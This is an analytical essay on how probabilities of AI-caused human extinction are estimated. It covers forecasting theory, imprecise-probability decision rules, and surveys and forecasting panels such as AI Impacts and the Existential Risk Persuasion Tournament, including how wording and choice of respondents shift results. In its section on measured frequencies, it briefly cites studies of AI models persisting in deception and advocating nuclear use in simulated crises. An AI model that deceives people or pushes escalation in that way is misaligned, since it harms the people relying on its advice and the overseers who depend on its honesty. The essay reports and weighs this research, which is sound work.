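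Theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory links computing power to human extinction.

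A forecaster with neither must ask people to trust her judgement. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, such subjective probabilities need only be consistent with each other, so a forecaster can be consistent and still badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't tell from her record whether she is badly wrong. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first could be 95% sure of scoring higher.

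That example exaggerates the difficulty, because the two forecasters answer different questions and very few of the questions concern rare events. A test of only rare events would expose the fault much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if her 1% were accurate, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. The stronger objection is that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies may have no skill at forecasting AI extinction.

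The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that new data may never bring people's estimates closer together. If optimists and pessimists both expected this year to pass without a catastrophe, a year without one gives neither group a reason to change its estimate. The same evidence can even push their estimates in opposite directions. When an AI finds many unknown software flaws, a pessimist may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, while an optimist may conclude that governments have had a useful warning.

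The post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't help. That claim is true only if the pessimists' theory predicted no trouble in that time. A theory that gave catastrophe a 10% chance every year would give 20 years without one only a 12% chance, so those years would be good evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can give probabilities to unique events, and largely agree with blogger Scott Alexander's defense of the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Their objection is about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and oppose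 restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

### Objections to the term p(doom)

Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike the term "p(doom)". Isaac King, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it can refer to different events and periods, each with its own cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's estimate). How soon anyone could build superintelligence is a major crux for extinction by 2030, but for extinction at any time in the future, it matters much less than whether alignment is possible. Replacing "doom" with "existential catastrophe" doesn't remove the ambiguity, because Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses several rival definitions of that term.

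King also thinks the term p(doom) is unpersuasive. Explicit probabilities sound strange to most people and are easy to dismiss as made up, and a high p(doom) has become a way to signal membership in the group of people worried about AI. Even officials who know the term can use it oddly. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic.

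A reader of their essay raised a deeper problem, which is that AI risk has no baseline from which a government could measure how much a policy would change it. For asteroids, the baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no equivalent, because people build it, and companies already work on making it controllable because customers want that. A government can still compare the risk under two specific policies without deciding which of them counts as doing nothing, so the reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here doesn't follow. But the lack of a baseline does mean that a p(doom) that doesn't specify a policy is of little use in choosing one.

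One commenter on King's post suggested replacing the single probability with two, one for the arrival of AGI and one for doom if it arrives. Another doubted that two arbitrary-seeming numbers would be more persuasive than one. Splitting the estimate adds no evidence, but it can show whether two people disagree about when AGI will arrive or about what it will do.

### Choosing without a single number

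A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. The ten-year pause in the earlier example would do as much harm as a 2% chance of extinction and would halve the risk, so it is worth having only if the risk is above 4%. A government that accepts both assumptions and rejects the pause is acting as if the risk were below 4%, even if it never states a figure.

The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. The testing requirement in the previous section was worth having at any risk above 0.2%. A government that adopts only policies that would help even if the risk were negligible would have to reject it. That government would be relying on a judgement that the risk is below 0.2%, or that anyone who thinks otherwise hasn't justified imposing the test. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay when it appeared on AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate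 the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

An alternative is to choose using a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person who does this to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. Its example is an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can make both choices best, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Whether it is reasonable to make both choices is disputed, because people may suspect that whoever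 offers the bet has rigged the urn.

A range of probabilities doesn't determine a choice without a decision rule. Troffaes (2018) compares several such rules in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Suppose the government thinks the risk of extinction could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. If the risk is 25%, the total harm is equivalent to a 14.5% chance of extinction with a pause and a 25% chance without one. If the risk is 0.1%, the total harm is equivalent to about a 2% chance with a pause and a 0.1% chance without one.

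| Rule | How it chooses | Advice on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Takes the option whose worst expected result is least bad | Pause |
| Γ-maximax | Takes the option whose best expected result is best | Don't pause |
| Maximality | Rules out an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Either |
| E-admissibility | Allows any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |

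Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options, because maximality may allow a compromise that isn't best at any probability. If the range shrinks to a single probability, all four rules give the same advice as ordinary expected value. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point this out for three of the four.

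The cautious rule, Γ-maximin, can lead to extreme policies. The expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, which can be read as the ends of a range. (Lohn warns that this reading can fail when experts conflict, but here there is only one.) The rule uses only the top of the range, so a government following it would accept a pause that did as much harm as a 49% chance of extinction, provided the pause halved the risk. The less the expert knows, the more harm the government would accept. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" to motivate more aggressive policy. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody knows much, but his method pushes governments towards the intervention that theirs discourages.

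The rule's recommendation can also reverse when somebody thinks of a new danger. Suppose officials can't exclude the possibility that pausing would hand the lead to a reckless rival and raise the risk to 30%. Pausing would then have the worse worst case, so the rule would forbid it.

Permissive rules have a different fault. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the opposite. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But maximality allows a person who thinks the event's probability is somewhere between 10% and 80% to reject each bet in turn, and so miss the guaranteed $5. Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga didn't prove this, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes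 a rule intended to meet Elga's challenge. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule, so a government that replaced its estimate with a range would then have to settle which rule to use.

### What a public figure reveals

Molly Hickman, who then worked for Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, but that people interpret them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, and they claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. Hickman asks what range they mean and how large the increase would be.

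Numbers make large disagreements obvious. In a debate about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. If they had instead said only that they took the risk seriously, as both truthfully could have, listeners might have thought they disagreed only about regulation.

Numbers also let readers catch mistakes, including one in Hickman's own example. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person raises the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance of both the attack and extinction can't be higher than the chance of extinction overall, so the attack can raise the estimate to at most one in 10,000. Nobody could have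 noticed the error if the person had gone from "negligible" to "very small".

This undermines the idea that governments would be safer with words alone, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the numbers lack a basis. Katja Grace, in *How do we make uncertainty usable*, notes that institutions in other areas already have to deal with subjective probabilities and events that don't repeat, and suggests producing estimates of AI risk that those institutions could accept.

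### Replacing ignorance with measured frequencies

If ignorance is the main problem, the most useful research reduces it. For example, turning over a fourth side of Lohn's die would shrink the gap between Belief and Plausibility from 50 percentage points to 33, whatever it showed. A star would raise the Belief in stars to 33% and leave the Plausibility at 67%, while a blank would leave the Belief at 17% and lower the Plausibility to 50%.

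For AI, Lohn wants research that turns unknowns into frequencies people can measure and then reduce. He cites evidence that models that had begun to deceive kept up the deception 85% of the time, and a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These figures replace guesses about how AI systems behave with counts, but neither is a probability of disaster. The simulations don't show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice, and Lohn says that most of the work remains. Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar evidence. They want forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because events can prove such forecasts wrong, along with studies of how people's work changes when they use AI.

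Measurements of today's AI may not apply to the systems people fear. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current technology. Repeating the same test on each new generation of models would help somewhat, by showing whether the frequency it measures rises or falls as models become more capable.

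As with the umbrella forecasts, reducing ignorance doesn't always help with a decision. Narrowing the government's range from 0.1–25% to 5–25% would show that the pause was worthwhile, but narrowing it to 3–5% wouldn't show whether it was.

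## What surveys and forecasting panels ask and find

Figures quoted as what "AI experts" think about extinction usually come from a few surveys and forecasting panels. The organisers rarely asked about extinction alone, and they chose different respondents, described different disasters and set different deadlines.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys it invited people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and it later included authors from six conferences and journals. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those in the earlier surveys, which makes the years easier to compare.

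In one of the original questions, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. These figures have no deadline and do not measure how likely the machines are to exist.

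Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it used three versions of this question:

- The probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome at any time had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
- The probability that they do so within the next 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.
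- The probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Respondents still gave it higher estimates, though different people estimated each probability.

None of the three versions of the question separates extinction from disempowerment. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone should answer 10%, and so should someone who is sure that humans will survive but sees a 10% chance that AI permanently takes power from them. The mean of 14.4% that Grey and Segerie cite for extinction within 100 years therefore covers both outcomes, and nobody can tell from the survey how much of it is for extinction.

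AI Impacts assigned the three versions of the question at random, according to its *FAQ*. Only 655 people answered the 100-year version, mainly because the others were given a different one; 95% of respondents answered one of the three. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known beforehand that extinction would come up.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the same researcher could be both hopeful about AI and worried that it might end humanity.

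The results of the December 2024 survey came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment at any time was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and a mean of 18%. Both sources are news reports rather than the survey paper.

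The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer these questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their answers. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

AI Impacts probably undersamples researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it finds names. It isn't clear how much including more of these researchers would change the results. SMARTmania describes a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda,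 put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

An older survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire that 170 of 549 invited people answered in 2012 and 2013. Assuming that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, respondents gave an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome a mean probability of 18%. The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among a group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so they had a large effect on the overall figure. The overall mean is close to the 2024 mean of 18.3% only by coincidence, because the two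 surveys asked about different events under different conditions and had different respondents.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The institute has since scored some of their short-range forecasts, but their extinction forecasts run to 2100.

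The tournament defined disaster more strictly than AI Impacts did. It defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Permanent disempowerment counted as neither unless it also killed enough people to meet one of these definitions.

The median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The median for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were 12% among the AI specialists and 2.1% among the superforecasters.

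The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The AI specialists' medians imply about a one in four chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would lead to extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply a little under one in five. These figures come from dividing one median by another, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual thinks. Evidence that survivors could rebuild after an AI disaster would thus leave most of the gap between the groups.

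The gap was far wider in the institute's 2024 project (20% against 0.12%), partly because the institute chose people from opposite ends of the debate. The tournament is therefore a better guide to how far specialists and superforecasters generally differ. Even there, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk was eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in rounds called waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For one question, participants estimated how likely AI was to kill over a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament.

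The institute asked for these forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2050, the medians were 1% and 5%.

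The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%, more than a twelvefold increase. Experts also place half of the risk in the rapid scenario after 2050, at least two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans. On these forecasts, a policy that protected people only while such systems were new would miss much of the risk.

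Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into protecting people.

The superforecasters thought smaller AI disasters were much more likely than extinction. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. The superforecasters had been much less worried than specialists about extinction in 2022, but they thought this event slightly more likely than the experts did, so they weren't generally complacent about AI.

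*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows how the word "catastrophic" can mislead. In this Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The experts judged that, if current practice continued, 18 of the risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Examples of such an outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a financial crash that killed nobody could qualify.

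### The survey of researchers' worries

A University College London survey appears to contradict the idea that many AI researchers fear extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that her team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" She read 3,718 of the open-ended answers and sorted them into categories. Only 3.4% fell under existential risk. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

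The 3.4% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The researchers did not give probabilities, so the figure doesn't show how likely they or the other 96.6% think extinction is. A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance that AI eventually kills everyone might well write "misinformation", because she is certain that AI is already spreading false news and she can do something about it. If every respondent shared her views, the survey could find no concern about extinction, while AI Impacts would report a median of 10%.

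The 2024 AI Impacts survey contains evidence that many researchers think somewhat like this. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information through AI worth substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

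Some of the fears behind high estimates of extinction risk fall into Karanam's other categories. Worries about aligning or controlling AI made up another 4% of answers, and worries about human disempowerment made up 1%. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, still a small minority, and some answers may have fallen into more than one. Karanam is right that most researchers are more concerned about how people use AI, but her article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong. The survey can't show whether the other researchers are unconcerned about extinction or only more concerned about something else.

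A smaller poll can be misread in the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of the 103 AI researchers questioned by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That figure is close to the 9% mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023, but it is the share of respondents who chose one answer. A researcher who gives disaster a 20% chance and otherwise expects a good outcome would probably have chosen a positive answer.

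### Which figures can be compared

The table arranges the probability estimates by event. The AI Impacts figures for 2022 and 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio. Numbers in brackets show how many people answered the question, where known, and a dash marks a missing figure. All the estimates concern harm caused by AI.

| Event defined | Deadline and condition | Who answered | Median | Mean |
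|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | No deadline, assuming machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts 2016 | 5% | – |
| Same | Same | AI Impacts 2022 (559) | 5% | 14% |
| Same | Same | AI Impacts 2023 (2,704) | 5% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome (existential catastrophe) | No deadline, assuming machines able to do most jobs | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (170 in the survey) | – | 18% |
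| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No deadline | AI Impacts 2022 (149) | 5% | 15.7% |
| Same | No deadline | AI Impacts 2023 (1,321) | 5% | 16.2% |
| Same | No deadline | AI Impacts 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Same | Within 100 years | AI Impacts 2023 (655) | 5% | 14.4% |
| Same, because humans can't control AI | No deadline | AI Impacts 2022 (162) | 10% | 20.5% |
| Same, because humans can't control AI | No deadline | AI Impacts 2023 (661) | 10% | 19.4% |
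| Extinction (population below 5,000) | By 2100 | Tournament 2022, AI specialists | 3% | – |
| Same | By 2100 | Tournament 2022, superforecasters | 0.38% | – |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Tournament 2022, AI specialists | 12% | – |
| Same | By 2100 | Tournament 2022, superforecasters | 2.1% | – |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow | Expert panel 2026, AI experts | 2% | – |
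| Same | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Expert panel 2026, AI experts | 10% | – |

Rows are safest to compare when they have the same event, deadline and condition. These are the AI Impacts results for the same question in different years, and the two tournament groups' answers to the same question. The two rows from the 2026 panel are also comparable because they differ only in the assumed speed of progress.

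Estimates for different events still support some weaker conclusions. The tournament's AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The second event is broader and has a later deadline, so the higher figure doesn't show that the two groups disagree.

The tournament and the 2026 panel defined a catastrophe in almost the same way, but only the panel's forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses. Someone who accepted the panel's 2% and 10% would have an overall estimate between them, as long as she thought the risk at other speeds of progress was also within that range. The tournament's AI specialists gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, so they must have seen more danger at some given speed than the panel's median expert did four years later. Experts could have changed their minds,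 or the two studies could have chosen different experts, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

Selection bias is an obvious possible explanation when a survey has a very high median. For example, leaders in AI safety who answered a questionnaire before a 2026 meeting gave a median probability of 25% to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them had chosen their careers because they considered the danger large.

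### What conditional questions reveal

Wave 9's questions separate how fast people expect AI to progress from how dangerous they think it would be at a given speed. Suppose two people accept the median expert's estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and assume for simplicity that nothing in between is possible. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it an 80% chance, their overall estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. Because they agree about how dangerous AI is at each speed, they need only evidence about the speed of progress to settle their disagreement.

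Many disagreements about extinction risk can't be explained by different expectations of how fast AI will progress. Hubinger gave extinction a probability above 10% within a decade. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave only a 5% probability by 2050 to a catastrophe that could leave nine tenths of humanity alive. If new results convinced that expert that rapid progress was certain, most of the gap would remain. They would still have to discuss what very capable AI is likely to do and whether people could stop it.

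Experts and the leaders of AI laboratories differ partly because they expect different speeds of progress. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top laboratories do. A laboratory leader could therefore agree with every conditional forecast in Wave 9 and still have a higher overall estimate than the median expert.

Conditional forecasts also show in advance how an estimate should change. By the end of 2030, people will know which of the two scenarios was closer. The woman with an overall estimate of 3.6% should lower it to 2% if progress turns out to be slow, or raise it to 10% if it is rapid. Her estimate has an 80% chance of falling by 1.6 points and a 20% chance of rising by 6.4, so she should expect it to change by about 2.6 points on average. If she leaves it at 3.6%, others can reasonably ask what else she has learned that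 offsets the evidence about progress.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk from each person's estimates. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. So if progress is slow, the median expert attributes most of the catastrophic risk to other dangers combined, although AI could still rank first among individual dangers, as harsimony claims it should.

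Judging by those figures, experts seem to see AI mainly as adding to the other dangers. In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10% of the 15% total risk, leaving 5 points for everything else. In the slow scenario, AI's 2% is about 30% of a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Some panelists disagreed because they thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe.

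Slowing AI down would not necessarily let a government cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because a world in which progress is slow for technical reasons may differ in other ways from one in which governments have forced companies to slow down. Under government restrictions, some countries might continue in secret, or companies might rush to catch up once the restrictions ended. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The forecasters' point about having less time to adapt is a reason to think that slowing down would remove some of that risk, but the figures don't show how much.

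The Delphi study came closer to forecasting what a policy would achieve. It asked its experts to rate the same 24 risks again, assuming people took pragmatic measures against them. The number of risks they rated as having more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 fell from 18 to five. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. The experts evidently thought practical measures would help a great deal, at least against disasters of that size. A government considering a testing requirement or a pause would need the same comparison for extinction, with separate forecasts for each policy and for slow and rapid AI progress.

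## How far the answers depend on wording, respondents and method

Two surveys of people with the same beliefs can report different figures, depending on how the organisers phrase the question, whether they ask for a percentage, who replies, and how they combine the replies. Some of these choices shift the figure by a fifth, and one has shifted it by a factor of 600,000.

### Wording

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides a good test of wording because each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The median answer was 10% for the version about humans failing to control AI and 5% for the other two, one of which had a 100-year deadline. The same pattern appeared in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may raise estimates simply by making a disaster easier to imagine.

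The doubled median exaggerates the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, because its median was 10%, which requires at least half of the answers to be that high. If a few of the people who answered 10% had rounded down to 5%, all three medians would have been the same. The means for the two versions without a deadline, 16.2% and 19.4%, differ by only a fifth.

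The time frame made little difference to the estimates. The mean was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit, which would mean that about nine tenths of the risk falls within the next century. Respondents may believe that, or they may have paid little attention to the time frame.

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in which year machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked the other half how likely this was by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Combining the two gave an even chance by 2047. The equivalent date for machines able to do every occupation was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Any estimate of extinction risk calculated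 from an arrival date will include these errors.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains that many of them are asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In some, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The complaint is fair for the question on "extremely bad" outcomes, but the direct extinction questions didn't include that assumption, and their medians were no lower. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. More detail might not have lowered the answers, since the one version that mentioned a cause got the highest ones.

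Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She concedes a more serious weakness, which is that the direct questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of what respondents feared, and several of them wrote in about other outcomes. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity therefore overstated the survey's findings.

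### Percentages and odds

The factor of 600,000 comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran as a comparison for its tournament. The institute's research director discusses the survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When asked for percentages, respondents gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

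The institute then went back to the same people, gave them eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With eight billion people alive, the public's earlier median for AI implies 160 million expected deaths, and the new one implies about 270.

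The institute had changed both the examples and the format, so this result doesn't show which mattered. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a lot. When the institute removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have been trying to say that the risk is very low.

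Grace doubts that this effect explains her own results. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. But the public did enter 5% for extinction from all causes, and then dropped to one in 15 million. Her other arguments are better. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny probability. Also, if comparing AI with other rare events lowered estimates, people who had thought about AI for longer should give lower figures, but respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher ones.

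At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the one-in-X question on superforecasters or AI experts. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee guessed that the question would affect them less, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower the AI specialists' 3% to one in 20,000.

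For ordinary risks, one can check whether examples make people's estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then raised this to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer was around one in 50,000. So examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and they can improve it. But nobody knows which familiar risk is as sensible a comparison for AI as lightning is for stings.

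### Who replies

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and 15% did. Grace says this response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys that send that many invitations. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%.

A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. If half of the 15% who responded gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance, they make up only 7.5% of the researchers invited. The share of all invited researchers who would say 5% or more could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of the 85% who did not respond.

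Grace has good evidence that the 5% median does not result from worried researchers being more likely to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few left when they saw the word "extinction". Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little".

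This evidence doesn't rule out the opposite bias, in which people who find the whole subject silly are underrepresented. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't take part for reasons related to their opinions. Suppose that these people all put the risk at zero and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If everyone's answers were included, the new median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. Grace reports that this answer is also 5%, so the median wouldn't change, largely because so many people chose exactly that number. A mean of 16.2% would fall to 14.8%.

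Other known differences in response rates either have little effect on the survey's risk estimates or lower them. Women replied about two thirds as often as researchers in general and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish only there never receive an invitation, so a higher response rate would not add their views. Mitchell ignored her own invitation and suspects that other busy, senior people do the same. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has taken money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned about existential risk from AI. Grace replies that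 much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents about $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

There is less reason to think the tournament's participants represent any wider group. Karger calls its experts a convenience sample, chosen from people who had applied to spend four months making forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

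Some of this selection may have made the gap between superforecasters and experts look smaller than it is. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they didn't think the risks were real, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to take part. Their absence would have made the superforecasters' median too high and the experts' too low. But the large share of effective altruists among the experts probably pushed their median up, so the net error isn't clear.

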